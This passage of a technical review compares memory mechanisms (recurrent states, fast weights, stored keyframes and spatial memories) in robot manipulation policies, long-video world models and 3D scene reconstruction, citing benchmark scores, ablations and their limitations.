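| Swap the food on two plates | 830 | 6 | 8 |
| Cover three blocks, then uncover the green one | 1,186 | 0 | 2 |
| Cover three blocks, then uncover them in reverse order | 1,480 | 0 | 9 |
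| Empty boxes, then refill them with matching items | 1,480 | 4 | 7 |
| Make a sandwich | 1,616 | 10 | 11 |
| Empty drawers, then refill them with matching items | 2,846 | 0 | 0 |

Overall, KEMO succeeded in 51.4% of trials, compared with 27.8% without memory. More than half of the gain came from the task of covering and uncovering the blocks in order. When two blocks are covered and the third is not, the image is the same whether the robot is about to cover the third block or has just uncovered it. A keyframe of all three blocks under their cups can distinguish the two cases.

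MemoryVLA, an earlier system that stores past features and merges similar ones, succeeded in only 1.4% of trials. It used a different pretrained model and one camera instead of three, so its score is weak evidence about whether merging features helps.

The team compared ways of choosing frames on the task of covering and uncovering blocks. Without the extra training weight near keyframes, event keyframes gave 3 successes in 12 trials, the most recent frames gave 1 and evenly spaced frames gave none. These differences are small enough to be chance. Adding the extra weight raised successes with event keyframes from 3 to 9, a larger effect than the choice of frames. The policy without memory was trained without this weighting, so comparing it with KEMO does not isolate the effect of memory.

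Zeng and colleagues suggest that evenly spaced frames did badly because a robot that has to retry a grasp takes longer than the demonstrations did, so the sampled frames show different moments from those in training. This mismatch may have mattered less in RoboMME, where frame sampling used 32 frames, than in KEMO, whose memory has only about as many slots as the task has stages.

KEMO still needs manual tuning. The team set the number of stored keyframes for each task according to its expected stages, and tuned the motion window and the minimum gap between keyframes. In the longest task, KEMO completed an average of 1.4 of the four scored stages, while π0.5 without memory completed none.

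## Recurrent memory on the same robot tasks after better training

Dai and colleagues suspected that unstable training had kept their recurrent robot policies at 22.4% or below on RoboMME. Later in 2026, two systems with fixed-size recurrent states scored about 57% on the same 16 tasks. The best stored-frame policy in the original comparison had scored 44.5%. One of the new systems used test-time training, as had the earlier policy that scored 22.4%. Both systems differed from the earlier recurrent policies in several ways, but ablations show that much of the improvement came from how the memory was trained.

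### Practising on longer sequences

A network trained on half a minute of history may never learn to remember five minutes. In *RoboTTT*, Jiang, Chebotar and colleagues (2026) measured how much a real two-armed robot benefits from longer training sequences. They added fast weights to all 16 layers of the movement-generating part of GR00T N1.7, NVIDIA's vision-language-action model. They trained the added layers on sequences of up to 8,000 time steps, about four and a half minutes at 30 steps per second.

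The team used truncated backpropagation to limit the computer memory this takes, and carried the fast weights from one segment to the next, much as Pasukonis and colleagues had done with Dreamer's state in the Memory Maze. The network therefore trained with a state that already contained minutes of history.

GR00T learns to produce movements by removing noise from them, and how the noise level was chosen also turned out to be essential. Training was unstable when the team used one noise level for a whole sequence, possibly because entire sequences were then too easy or too hard. Drawing a separate noise level for each short stretch of movement made training stable.

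The robot had to assemble part of a toy car, an electrical circuit and a toy robot. The average score in this table gives partial credit for completed stages, and the other columns count full successes:

| Policy | Average score | Toy car (2 min) | Circuit (1 min) | Toy robot (5 min) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboTTT | 79% | 9 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 2 of 10 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 56% | 3 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 0 of 10 |
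| Current observation only | 42% | 3 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 0 of 10 |

The Gated DeltaNet version had the same number of parameters as RoboTTT, with recurrent layers in the same places. Over all 50 trials, RoboTTT succeeded 24 times and Gated DeltaNet 11 times. That difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but the two successes on the toy robot could easily be due to chance.

Jiang and colleagues then varied the sequence length in pretraining. RoboTTT's average score rose from 43.9% with 1,000-step sequences to 71.5% with 8,000-step sequences, while Gated DeltaNet showed no such gain. These scores are lower than those in the table because they come from before some extra training on the toy car. In all cases, the final training on each task used only 1,000-step sequences, so the benefit of the longer sequences carried over from pretraining.

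The longer sequences could also provide up to twice as many time steps per update, since the team used 64 sequences per update at 1,000 steps and 16 at 8,000. Gated DeltaNet did not improve, which suggests that extra data alone was not enough.

The strongest evidence that RoboTTT used its memory comes from a test that began with a video of a person assembling a circuit. The instruction was always "assemble circuit", so only the video showed which circuit to build. RoboTTT built the right one in 6 of 10 trials and Gated DeltaNet in none.

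The advantage was much smaller when the robot could see what was wrong. After someone removed a part the robot had installed, RoboTTT put it back in 33 of 40 trials and Gated DeltaNet in 31. A policy that saw only the current observation did so in 21.

The team also trained the policies on recordings of a person correcting the robot's mistakes. Ordinary training on the corrections alone improved the two recurrent policies by 13% on average. When the fast weights also received the mistakes, but only the corrections counted towards the training error, RoboTTT improved by 36%. The Gated DeltaNet policy improved by 29% with the same method, so it could also learn to use some of its history.

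None of these tests compares RoboTTT with a policy that has a substantial stored memory. The only policy that stored observations kept a single past frame, and it scored 39.5% on the toy car, compared with 57% for the policy without a past frame.

### Training memory and policy in turn

In *T2Mem*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested test-time training on RoboMME again and raised the method's score to 56.8%. Like Dai and colleagues, they used π0.5, but they changed both where the memory gets its information and how it learns.

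RoboTTT's fast weights sit in the part of the model that produces movements. T2Mem places them between that part, the action expert, and the part that processes images and language. In each layer, 16 learned vectors attend to the image and language features and produce a summary $U_t$ of the current scene. This summary provides the query for reading the memory, and the keys and values for writing to it. If $R_t$ is what the memory returns, the action expert receives a version of

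$$\tilde U_t = U_t + \tanh(\alpha)\odot R_t.$$

As in KEMO, the learned gate starts almost closed, with $\alpha$ at 0.01. The policy reads from memory before writing to it, so the retrieved history excludes the current frame.

The summary cannot use the robot's movements or joint positions. If it could, the network might reduce its training error by continuing the previous movement, without learning what had happened in the task.

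Training starts with 20,000 updates of the policy without memory. After that, the team repeats two phases:

1. It freezes the policy and trains the memory for 500 updates. The error signal passes through the frozen action expert and back through the sequence to earlier writes.
2. It freezes the rules for reading and writing, and trains the policy for 500 updates to use what the memory returns. The fast weights still change during each episode.

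If the memory and the policy are trained together, the meaning of the memory's contents keeps changing while the policy learns to use them, and the memory's error signals come from a policy that is also changing. Samsami and colleagues described a similar problem in R2I, where the policy had to use features that the world model kept altering.

To test these changes, Liu and colleagues trained separate policies on two tasks: finding a cube covered during a video, and moving a cube by the method shown in a video. The full design succeeded in 84% of trials on the first task and 71% on the second. With the memory inside the action expert, as in RoboTTT, success fell to 30% and 26%. Training the memory and policy jointly gave results close to those of a policy without memory, even though both parts were updated at every step.

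These ablations help rule out state size as the main explanation. T2Mem's fast weights contain 9.5 million numbers, roughly 18 times as many as Dai and colleagues' version, but the jointly trained policy had just as many and still failed. The ablations are weaker evidence about RoboTTT itself, because Liu and colleagues copied where it places the memory but not its long pretraining.

T2Mem also writes a new observation more weakly when it would push the fast weights further in a direction they have already moved. This keeps a long run of similar frames from swamping an early one. In 20 episodes of the hidden-cube task, weakening these writes reduced the error in recalling early observations by 18.8 to 46.9%. The team did not measure the effect on task success.

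### Questions that only the state can answer

Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *MemJev*, left the arm's policy unchanged and trained a separate 9-billion-parameter model to choose what the arm does next. This high-level model scores a list of possible answers instead of generating text. At each decision it picks a subgoal, such as lifting a cup. When a new subgoal refers to an object, it also picks that object from positions marked in the image. A frozen version of π0.5 then carries out the subgoal.

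Three-quarters of the high-level model's layers are recurrent Gated DeltaNet layers, and the rest use attention. If the attention layers had access to every frame, the model could answer from those frames, and training would do little to make the recurrent state store anything. Park and colleagues therefore limited attention to the latest eight frames, both in training and in use. Older frames can affect a decision only through the recurrent state.

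The team also turned RoboMME's demonstrations into questions about events no longer in view, such as how many times the robot has finished a given step or which movement came first in the video. To answer correctly, the model must have stored the event. The error signal from a wrong answer travels back through the state at every frame, so it can change how the model records the event. Training the model only to choose the next subgoal gives a weaker signal about what to store, because many past events don't affect the next step.

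Fixed rules generated the questions from the benchmark's annotations and simulator records, so nobody had to label them by hand. At each decision, the model processes the question with a temporary copy of its state and then discards the copy, so the question doesn't alter the memory.

The team trained the model with and without its recurrent memory, and with and without the questions about past events. These are the success rates on RoboMME:

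| Training | With memory questions | Without memory questions |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent state and latest 8 frames | 57.3% | 47.6% |
| Latest 8 frames only | 38.2% | 33.5% |

The memory questions helped twice as much when the model had a state that could store the answers. Most of that gain came from tasks where the robot must identify an object or place from earlier events. Scores on those tasks rose from 42.5% to 65.3%. Counting tasks did not improve, probably because choosing the next subgoal in those tasks already requires knowing the count.

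Before this training, the recurrent layers carried little usable history. When attention covered only the current frame, the original model answered 35.7% of the memory questions correctly with its state and 31.2% without it. After training, it answered 91.1% correctly with the state and 33.7% without it. The state stayed the same size, and the improvement came from training the model directly on what to remember, as with the GRU that learned object positions in the Memory Maze.

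Jiang and colleagues suspected that Gated DeltaNet did poorly in their tests because its linear update was too weak to extract structure from long, repetitive robot recordings. MemJev complicates that explanation because it uses the same update rule and remembers well. But its recurrent layers were already part of a pretrained model, and it receives far fewer frames, so the choice of rule seems to matter less than learning conditions like these.

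With the same frozen policy and test episodes, MemER, which stores selected keyframes, scored 42.5%. The policy scored 33.8% with subgoals from a vision-language model that had no stored images, and 81.3% with perfect subgoals. MemJev still scored 56.1% with a 4-billion-parameter model, the size MemER used, so its larger model doesn't explain its lead over MemER. But their training data also differed, since MemER learned from annotated keyframes and subgoals, and MemJev from tens of thousands of questions.

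Park and colleagues also tested the three high-level models on a real robot that watched a person handle identical cups. The table shows how often each model chose the right cup:

| What the robot had to remember | Subgoals without stored images | MemER | MemJev |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which cup hid a capsule after several swaps | 11 of 30 | 10 of 30 | 24 of 30 |
| Which cup the person lifted at a given point in the sequence | 42 of 50 | 31 of 50 | 47 of 50 |
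| Which cup the person tapped a given number of times | 18 of 30 | 23 of 30 | 30 of 30 |

For this comparison, the model without stored images in RoboMME received ten evenly spaced past frames as well as the current one. It succeeded 42 times on the second task, which shows that even simple frame sampling can work well when the frames happen to capture the event.

### Learning from actions or from recall

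T2Mem learned what to store only from the error in its actions, whereas MemJev also learned from questions about the past. Ye, Xia and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mem-TTT* that action errors are a poor training signal for memory. They trained fast weights in different ways, then tested how often the stored summary could be used to identify the correct stretch of history among 512 candidates. Training to reconstruct past observations gave 16.8% accuracy. Training to predict actions gave 5.2%, below the 7.2% from an untrained memory.

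Mem-TTT therefore trains its memory to reconstruct past image features and movements before it trains the policy. This raised π0.5's score on RoboMME from 18.3% to 34.7%, 12.7 points above Dai and colleagues' test-time training. But T2Mem scored 56.8% without recall training. Action errors can evidently be enough to train the memory if it receives suitable features and the policy stays fixed while it learns. Mem-TTT and T2Mem differ in too many ways to show which training signal is better in general.

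Ye and colleagues also found that long chains of writes can erase early information. They trained fast weights for four writes and ran them for 128, after which the memory recalled early events less accurately than if it had stored nothing. To prevent this, they restart the fast weights after every four writes and save a summary, then merge every four summaries into one, and so on. An event in a history of 64 writes then passes through at most 12 updates on its way to the final summary. The system is partly a stored memory because it keeps several summaries side by side.

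The memory in *DRAM* (Zhao, Shan and colleagues, 2026) also learns from action errors alone. They attached a delta-rule memory to a frozen image and language model, and trained the memory together with the action expert. The frozen model gives the memory a stable set of features to learn from.

Applying the ordinary delta rule to the patches of an image one at a time makes the result depend on their order, although the camera captured them all at once. DRAM instead writes the whole frame in one step. If $\bar S$ is the old memory after some fading, the new memory is

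$$S_t = \arg\min_S\; \tfrac12\lVert S-\bar S\rVert^2 + \tfrac12\sum_i w_i\lVert S k_i - v_i\rVert^2.$$

The first term keeps the memory close to its old contents, and the second makes it return the right value $v_i$ for the key $k_i$ of every patch, with weight $w_i$.

DRAM averaged 57.8% on RMBench, a set of nine two-armed tasks that require memory, compared with 42.0% for the benchmark's own memory policy, Mem-0, and 10.4% for π0.5 without memory. The comparison is rough because the training and test procedures differed. Zhao and colleagues report 50 trials per task, but several of their scores, such as 65%, can't come from 50 trials and could come from 20. On a real robot, the same base policy completed a full machine-loading sequence in 17 of 20 trials with DRAM and in none without it.

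*Test-Time Training as Residual Memory for Robot Policies* (2026) combines fast weights with an explicit memory. It first trains the new components while the explicit memory and the policy stay frozen, then trains everything together. Like T2Mem, it gives the recurrent memory a stable policy to learn from at the start.

### Erasing, freezing and swapping the state

Rathi found that RoboMME's original test-time training policies did not measurably benefit from the video. The newer recurrent systems went through stricter tests of whether they use what they have stored.

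Liu and colleagues built 50 pairs of episodes in which three containers looked the same but the cube had been under different ones. They gave T2Mem its own memory of the video, an empty memory, or the memory from the other episode in the pair:

| Memory | Correct container |
|---|---|
| From the right video | 300 of 300 |
| Empty | 101 of 300 |
| From the conflicting video | 1 of 300 |

With an empty memory, the policy did about as well as guessing among three containers. It almost always failed when given the wrong memory, so it was acting on what the memory contained.

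The timing of the writes also mattered. When T2Mem was limited to eight writes, all before the containers covered the cubes, it succeeded in 76.7% of trials, the same rate as when it wrote throughout the video. When all eight writes came after the cubes were covered, it succeeded in 20.7%. Turning off all writes lowered success by 82.7 percentage points on this task, by 64.7 on a counting task and by 41.3 on the task of copying how a cube was moved.

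Park and colleagues changed MemJev's state in several ways while leaving its weights alone:

| State | All tasks | Counting | Permanence | Reference | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 57.3% | 67.0% | 49.5% | 65.3% | 47.5% |
| Rebuilt from the latest 8 frames | 26.8% | 16.0% | 39.0% | 26.0% | 26.0% |
| Frozen once the robot starts to act | 39.5% | 13.0% | 42.0% | 57.0% | 46.0% |
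| Opening video left out | 33.9% | 68.5% | 21.5% | 35.0% | 10.5% |
| Swapped with another episode's state | 36.6% | 42.0% | 45.0% | 28.0% | 31.5% |

Freezing the state ruined counting, which depends on what the robot has done so far, but hardly affected imitation, which depends on the video. Leaving out the video ruined imitation but hardly affected counting. Swapping did less damage than in T2Mem's test, probably because another episode of the same task often calls for the same next step, whereas Liu and colleagues had chosen pairs that conflicted.

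MemJev's state also retained information well beyond the eight visible frames. Between 51 and 65 seconds after the video ended, MemJev chose the correct subgoal in 70.6% of decisions, compared with 30.6% when its state was rebuilt from recent frames.

But erasing a policy's state can exaggerate how much the policy gains from having one. Zhao and colleagues tested DRAM on LIBERO-10, a set of tasks that π0.5 solves 96% of the time without memory. DRAM scored 99%. When the team reset its state every 8, 32 or 128 frames, its success rate fell to between 73 and 76%, far below π0.5's, because DRAM had come to rely on an uninterrupted state even though the tasks hardly required one.

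The same caution applies to MemJev. Rebuilding its state lowered its score by 30.5 points, but this tested the model in a condition it had not been trained on. A model trained from the start with only the latest eight frames scored 38.2%, so the gain from the recurrent memory is closer to 19 points, which is still large.

### Decision times

MemJev took a median of 158 milliseconds per decision, compared with 1,797 for MemER on the same graphics processor. The time MemJev spent on its memory stayed at about 112 milliseconds, while MemER's rose from an average of 1,752 to 2,387 near the end of an episode.

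The advantage was smaller over a whole episode, at 19.7 seconds of computation against 39.4. About 12% of MemJev's decisions require it to locate an object, which involves calling additional models.

Most of this speed doesn't depend on recurrence. MemER writes its subgoals word by word and processes its images again for each decision, while MemJev scores ready-made answers in a single pass. Park and colleagues separated these effects by giving a smaller model different kinds of memory and asking it a question after 128 frames:

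| What the model uses | Time per question | Memory kept between questions | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest 8 frames, processed again | 39 ms | none | 75.9% |
| All frames, processed again | 303 ms | none | 90.5% |
| All frames, with cached keys and values | 44 ms | 362 MB | 90.5% |
| Recurrent state and latest 8 frames | 44 ms | 73 MB | 89.6% |

Keeping every frame in a cache was just as fast as using the recurrent state, and slightly more accurate. The recurrent state did save storage, about 2.4 MB for each additional frame. That would matter for a robot that runs all day, but it is only about 50 MB for an average RoboMME episode. The accuracy figures are for recorded questions, so they don't show whether a robot with the full cache would complete more tasks.

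Liu and colleagues found that T2Mem ran about three times as fast as frame sampling and 69 times as fast as MemER. They used different hardware from Park and colleagues, so their results don't show whether T2Mem or MemJev is faster.

### Short histories and large states

T2Mem and MemJev retain information for a minute or more, but they receive few frames. Both normally update their memory once every 16 control steps, so an average RoboMME episode gives them about 13 to 71 frames, depending on the task. The 2018 LSTM had to process at least 2,600. MemJev's recurrent layers make 64 small updates per frame, one for each part of the image, but during training the error signal reached every one of them. Of these systems, only RoboTTT trained on thousands of time steps, with the error signal cut between segments.

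Their states are also far larger than those of the LSTMs in earlier experiments. An LSTM with 512 cells stores 1,024 numbers, while T2Mem stores 9.5 million and MemJev 12.6 million, about ten thousand times as many. The new results therefore show that recurrent memory can work well on these tasks, but they do not show that an ordinary LSTM would work well with the same training.

The average scores of 56.8% and 57.3% also hide large differences between tasks. Park and colleagues ran all the systems in this table except T2Mem, whose scores come from Liu and colleagues:

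| Task | Frame sampling | MemER | T2Mem | MemJev | Perfect subgoals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop a moving cube on time | 46.0% | 2.7% | 70.0% | 22.0% | 34.0% |
| Retrace a path around sticks | 65.3% | 4.7% | 78.7% | 40.7% | 58.0% |
| Place a cube on the target used first, second or later in a video | 42.0% | 30.7% | 30.0% | 82.7% | 98.7% |
| Find a cube covered while pressing a button | 22.0% | 77.3% | 59.3% | 45.3% | 96.7% |
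| The same, but the containers swap places | 17.3% | 20.0% | 20.0% | 15.3% | 77.3% |

Frame sampling did better than MemJev at stopping the cube and retracing the path. This is weak evidence against MemJev's memory, because its frozen policy would have done worse than frame sampling on both tasks even with perfect subgoals. T2Mem, which passes its memory directly to the action expert, did better than frame sampling on both.

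Stored keyframes still did clearly better than both recurrent systems at finding a cube that was covered while the robot pressed a button. All of these systems did badly when the containers also changed places, because the robot then has to update the position it remembers. MemJev had the same difficulty with recordings of real cups that it had not seen in training. It always identified the cup that first covered a capsule, but after the swaps it chose the right cup in only 65 of 100 cases.

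Explicit memories have improved even more since the original RoboMME comparison. *ReflexMem* (Zhong, Lai and colleagues, 2026) uses small image-processing programs to detect events and write them to a readable record, with entries such as "2 of 3 pours completed". The system checks that a robot's action succeeded before recording its result. It scored 92.9% on RoboMME, far above either recurrent system.

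Unlike T2Mem, ReflexMem had a coding agent choose the programs for each task, learned to recognise success from simulator records, and could use prewritten movements on nine tasks. The prewritten movements don't explain most of its lead, since it scored 93.3% on the eleven tasks where π0.5 produced nearly all the actions.

Zhong and colleagues also show that a memory can miss brief events if it samples too rarely. In one of their real-robot tasks, a lamp blinked for about 0.3 seconds at a time, and the robot had to scoop beans once for every blink. With one observation per block of actions, even a perfect lamp detector would have counted the blinks correctly in only 8.6% of cases. Better training can't fix this, because a recurrent network never receives the blinks that fall between observations.

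## Long video: returning to a place seen earlier

A video model may have to remember what a whole place looked like, while the robots in RoboMME had to remember a few events on one tabletop. One kind of video model, called an action world model, receives a first frame, a text description and a series of camera movements, and generates what the camera would see, one segment at a time. To test its memory, researchers turn the camera away from part of the scene and then back, and check whether the scene is unchanged. A model that has forgotten a red toy can still generate a sharp, believable picture with a blue toy in its place, or no toy.

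### One generator, several memories

In *Echo-Memory*, King, Xue and colleagues (2026) compared several kinds of memory inside the same video generator. They kept the training data, number of training steps and camera controls the same, so only the way the generator stored and read the past varied.

The hardest test, "open-domain return", used game-style scenes from outside the training data, with a distinctive toy-like object added using an image editor. The camera turned 45 degrees away and came back. A vision-language model then compared the end of the video with the original picture and scored it from 0 to 100, based on the object's appearance (45%), whether the object was there (25%), the camera's viewpoint (20%) and the background (10%).

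Another test, called replay, measured image quality. The generator followed a camera path from the dataset, and the team compared its frames with the true ones. The last column gives the result as PSNR, a logarithmic measure of pixel error on which higher is better:

| Memory | Return score | Replay PSNR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 frame, the start of the current segment | 12.25 | 10.03 |
| 5 frames | 50.75 | 11.92 |
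| 20 frames | 58.63 | 12.54 |
| Past frames, weighted by importance | 22.38 | 8.65 |
| Past frames, shortened to a quarter of the length | 43.25 | 9.88 |
| Compact spatial memory | 6.00 | 13.60 |
| State-space memory, hybrid | 34.75 | 12.69 |
| State-space memory, block-wise | 69.00 | 9.59 |

The versions with 5 and 20 frames retrieved earlier frames whose field of view overlapped with the new segment. The first four retrieved frames raised the return score by 38.5 points, and the next fifteen raised it by 7.9.

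A recurrent memory scored highest, but its 10.4-point lead over 20 stored frames is uncertain. Each return score averages eight cases, so a single case changing from a perfect score to zero would move the average by 12.5 points, more than that lead. The state-space versions may also have had a few stored frames to draw on, because the study used five context frames by default. Both memories outscored the compact spatial one by far too much for these doubts to affect that comparison.

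Whether people or the vision-language model score the videos probably matters little, because their scores had a correlation of 0.96 on a subset of the videos. But the average score in that subset was only about 20, so the comparison is weaker evidence of how reliably the model judges good videos.

### Why image quality gave a different ranking

The compact spatial memory had the best replay PSNR in the table and the worst return score. It summarises the scene as a small grid of features, which King and colleagues argue can record roughly where things are but has little room to record which thing is where. Replay hardly tests this, because the object stays in view along the recorded path and the generator can continue from the frames it has just produced. When the camera turns away and comes back, the generator has to recreate the object from memory.

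The block-wise state-space memory had the opposite result. King and colleagues suggest that the network used some of its capacity to summarise the past, which left less for matching each frame pixel by pixel.

The PSNR scores were also low for every memory. A PSNR of 9.59 corresponds to a typical pixel error of about a third of the full brightness range, and 13.60 to about a fifth. At this level, a blurry frame can easily score higher than a sharp one in which everything is slightly out of place, so the differences are weak evidence of what the model remembered.

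One variant shows that a better replay score need not come from memory. The generator could not read the spatial grid, yet its replay PSNR rose to 14.66, the highest in the study, and its return score rose from 6.00 to 15.50. The best method of reading the grid raised the return score only to 17.12.

Spatial memory can work better if it keeps more detail. *Video World Models with Long-term Spatial Memory* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a generator that builds a 3D point cloud of the static parts of the scene and renders it from each new camera position as a guide. Because the points are too sparse for fine detail, the generator also stores keyframes, adding one whenever the camera reveals a large enough new area. When the camera returned to earlier views, its PSNR was 19.10, compared with at most 12.16 for three other generators. The generators differed in more than memory, so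 the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of memory.

### A state that the generator cannot bypass

The two state-space memories in Echo-Memory used the same generator and training, but one scored 34.75 and the other 69.00. In the weaker one, the hybrid, recurrence is a light addition to the generator's ordinary attention over time. The network can therefore learn to make good frames mostly through attention, making little use of the recurrent state.

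In the block-wise version, the state is part of the main computation. At regular intervals through the network's depth, a block reads the state, updates it and passes it on. Because the generator always uses the state, training is more likely to put useful information in it. Park and colleagues created a similar training pressure in MemJev, their robot memory, by limiting attention to the latest eight frames.

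This explanation is plausible but untested, because King and colleagues did not erase the state during the turn or replace it with one from another video, as Liu and colleagues did with their robot's memory.

### Does the right memory matter?

Tiwari, Bhalla and colleagues (2026), in *Does Video Memory Use What It Retrieves?*, ran swapping tests on several video models with stored memory. At the moment a model read from memory, they replaced what it received and left everything else alone. If $S(v)$ is the score with memory content $v$ and $S_0$ the score without any, the share of the benefit that survives the swap is

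$$\rho(v) = \frac{S(v)-S_0}{S(v_{\text{correct}})-S_0}.$$

One of the models, V-JEPA 2, predicts a compact description of the next image instead of its pixels. The team froze it and trained only a small added memory, which supplied features from earlier visits to the same place. The correct memory cut the prediction error from 0.1309 to 0.0451, but almost none of this improvement depended on recalling the right place. An average of memories from the training data cut the error to 0.0467, which is 98.1% of the improvement, and a memory from the wrong scene worked as well as the correct one.

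The average is the same vector every time, so a system could use it without storing or retrieving any frames of the current video. Tiwari and colleagues think such a memory repairs the model's internal features by moving them towards typical values. They tested this idea on a similar model, DINO-WM. As they made the average less like a real memory, the benefit fell from 102% to 1%. It also disappeared when they changed the signal's direction but kept its strength the same.

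Other models depended much more on the content of the memory. The table shows the share of the benefit that remained after each swap, with the SAM 2 figures worked out from its scores when the memory was set to zero:

| Model and task | Memory from elsewhere | Average memory |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2, features of a revisited place | 100% | 98% |
| DINO-WM, features of a revisited place | 93% | 100% |
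| WorldMem, Minecraft video | 44% | 62% |
| SAM 2, outlining a visible object | 1% | −6% |
| SAM 2, outlining an object that has reappeared | −9% | −8% |

SAM 2 marks the outline of a chosen object throughout a video. When it received a memory of another object, its score fell from 0.926 to 0.182 on objects that were mostly visible, and from 0.459 to 0.000 on objects that had been out of view for at least five frames. The current frame doesn't show which object the user chose, so the model has to get that from memory.

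WorldMem, which generates Minecraft video from stored frames, fell in between. "Elsewhere" in the table means a different recording in a different type of landscape, and the average came from the same scene. A memory of the wrong place from the same recording kept 94.1% of the benefit. This may be partly because PSNR compares whole frames, so a memory with the right colours and terrain gets most of the picture right. The percentages could also be too high. WorldMem can't run without its memory, so the team used a memory of zeros as the baseline, and if zeros disrupt the model, any realistic memory will look helpful.

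A higher score with memory than without it therefore doesn't show that a model remembers the past. In the V-JEPA 2 case, developers could have spent months improving retrieval without any gain, because memory from the wrong scene already worked as well as memory from the right one. Echo-Memory's return test is harder to pass with a generic memory, because most of the score depends on one distinctive object. Swapping the stored frames would still help check how much of the rise from 12.25 to 58.63 came from remembering that object.

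### Learning which frames to recall

When the right content does matter, the result also depends on how well the model retrieves it. WorldMem and the 20-frame version of Echo-Memory both choose frames by a fixed rule based on the camera's field of view. Such a rule can choose a useless frame if the camera pointed in the right direction but a wall blocked its view.

In Kim, Bar and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Recall*, the model learns what to retrieve from how much each stored frame helps. During training, the true next frame is known. The system measures how likely the generator considers that frame when given a set $C$ of stored frames, and calls the logarithm of this likelihood the set's utility, $u(C)$. If $s(C)$ is the score that the retrieval network gives the same set before seeing the future, the network trains towards the probabilities

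$$q(C) \propto \exp\big(s(C)+u(C)\big).$$

Sets that made the true future more likely therefore gain probability. In use, the network has to choose based on the information available at the time, such as when and where the camera recorded each frame and what the frame shows. It also learns how much weight to give each kind of information.

The team tested this on Minecraft routes that returned to earlier places. On return, PSNR was 13.2 with the most recent frames, 15.4 with WorldMem's rule and 17.3 with learned retrieval. Learned retrieval also did better than WorldMem's rule when both used only time and camera position.

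In another test, a second agent walked back and forth in a corridor and was only sometimes visible through a doorway. The model had to predict where that agent would be when the camera entered the corridor. It was right in 32.4% of cases with WorldMem's rule and in 67.1% with learned retrieval from time and position. With an extra signal showing which stored frames contained the agent, accuracy reached 94.6%.

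Kim and colleagues also show one example, a pair of recordings that end with the same view of a closed fridge and the same action of opening it. Someone had put a tomato in the fridge in only one recording. The model generated the tomato only for that recording, so its prediction depended on the right past event.

None of these tests includes a recurrent memory, but their results are relevant to comparing stored frames with one. With a better selection rule, the 20 stored frames in Echo-Memory might have matched the block-wise state.

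### A recurrent state beyond its training length

Researchers who reconstruct 3D scenes from video can measure forgetting more precisely, because they can compare the estimated camera path with the true one. *Continuous 3D Perception Model with Persistent State* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced CUT3R, a recurrent network whose state is a fixed number of vectors. The network updates this state with each new image, and uses the state and the image to estimate the camera's position and the 3D location of every pixel.

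CUT3R trained on sequences of at most 64 frames, and its estimates drift on much longer videos. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *TTT3R*, trace part of this problem to the update rule, which they write as

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + \beta_t \odot \operatorname{softmax}(Q_{S} K_{X}^\top)\, V_{X}.$$

The state $S$ supplies the queries, and the image $X$ supplies the keys and values. In CUT3R, $\beta_t$ is always 1. Because the softmax weights add up to 1, every image changes the state at full strength, even if it shows only a blank wall. *TTSA3R* (2026) describes this as overwriting the state at every frame. The network computes the new state from the old one, but it permanently loses any information it doesn't copy.

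TTT3R keeps CUT3R's weights and changes only $\beta_t$. For each vector in the state, it averages how well the vector's query matches the image's keys, then applies a sigmoid to get a $\beta_t$ between 0 and 1, so a poor match leads to a small update. This needs no extra training, and the system still runs at 20 frames per second in 6 GB of memory.

The team measured the average error in camera position on TUM-dynamics, a set of indoor recordings with moving people. The table also includes Point3R, which uses a stored memory:

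| System | 90 frames | 1,000 frames |
|---|---|---|
| CUT3R | 0.046 | 0.173 |
| CUT3R with a learned gate | not given | 0.154 |
| CUT3R, state reset every 100 frames | not given | 0.126 |
| TTT3R | 0.028 | 0.106 |
| TTT3R, state reset every 100 frames | not given | 0.093 |
| Point3R | 0.075 | out of memory after 700 |

TTT3R's error was about 39% lower than CUT3R's at both 90 and 1,000 frames, and both errors grew almost fourfold between those lengths. The new rule therefore seems to improve the updates in general but not to stop errors from growing on long videos. Some growth is expected because small errors add up over a longer camera path.

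Deleting CUT3R's state every 100 frames lowered the error by 27%, even though each reset erases what the state had stored, so forgetting is only part of the problem. Chen and colleagues suggest that on long videos the state drifts into values that did not occur in training and that the network can't process correctly. A reset returns the state to values like those in training, and the system joins the separate stretches using its own estimates of the camera's position. Without resets, even TTT3R fails beyond 1,000 frames.

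Results with learned gates also suggest that the length of training sequences matters. Chen and colleagues trained several kinds of gate on sequences of up to 64 frames, and the best did worse than TTT3R's untrained rule. The gates improved with longer training sequences, but sequences of more than 64 frames did not fit in the memory of the team's 48 GB graphics processors.

### Storing features by their position

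*Point3R* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) stores the past as separate entries, each with a position in 3D space and 768 numbers describing what is there. It divides every new image into patches and creates one entry per patch. If an existing entry is close enough, the new one replaces it. Otherwise the system adds the new entry, so the memory grows as the camera explores.

"Close enough" means within a twentieth of the diagonal of a box around everything stored so far. That is 30 centimetres in a room with a 6-metre diagonal, but 2 metres on a floor with a 40-metre diagonal, where a new view of a chair could replace the entry for a table beside it. Point3R can therefore lose detail even though its memory has no fixed size.

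Stored memory had no clear advantage on short videos. With three to five images per scene, the average error of the reconstructed points was 0.124 for Point3R and 0.126 for CUT3R. At 90 frames, Point3R's camera positions were less accurate than CUT3R's. On longer videos, Chen and colleagues found that Point3R estimated camera positions better than CUT3R until it ran out of memory, although it had trained on sequences of at most eight frames. They also found that TTT3R reconstructed 3D scenes more accurately than Point3R, so a better update rule was enough for a recurrent state to outperform this stored memory.

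In *Slot3R*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) then improved the stored memory without retraining. They argue that two observations can lie close together and still show different surfaces, or the same surface from different sides. Slot3R divides space into cells and keeps several entries in each. It merges a new observation with an old one only if their features are similar. Otherwise, it stores the new observation in a free slot or, when the cell is full, replaces the entry with the lowest confidence.

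With 300 to 500 frames from 7Scenes, a set of indoor recordings, this change reduced the average error of Point3R's reconstructed points by 57 to 63%. Slot3R had the best reconstruction results on this dataset among the methods compared, which included CUT3R and TTT3R.

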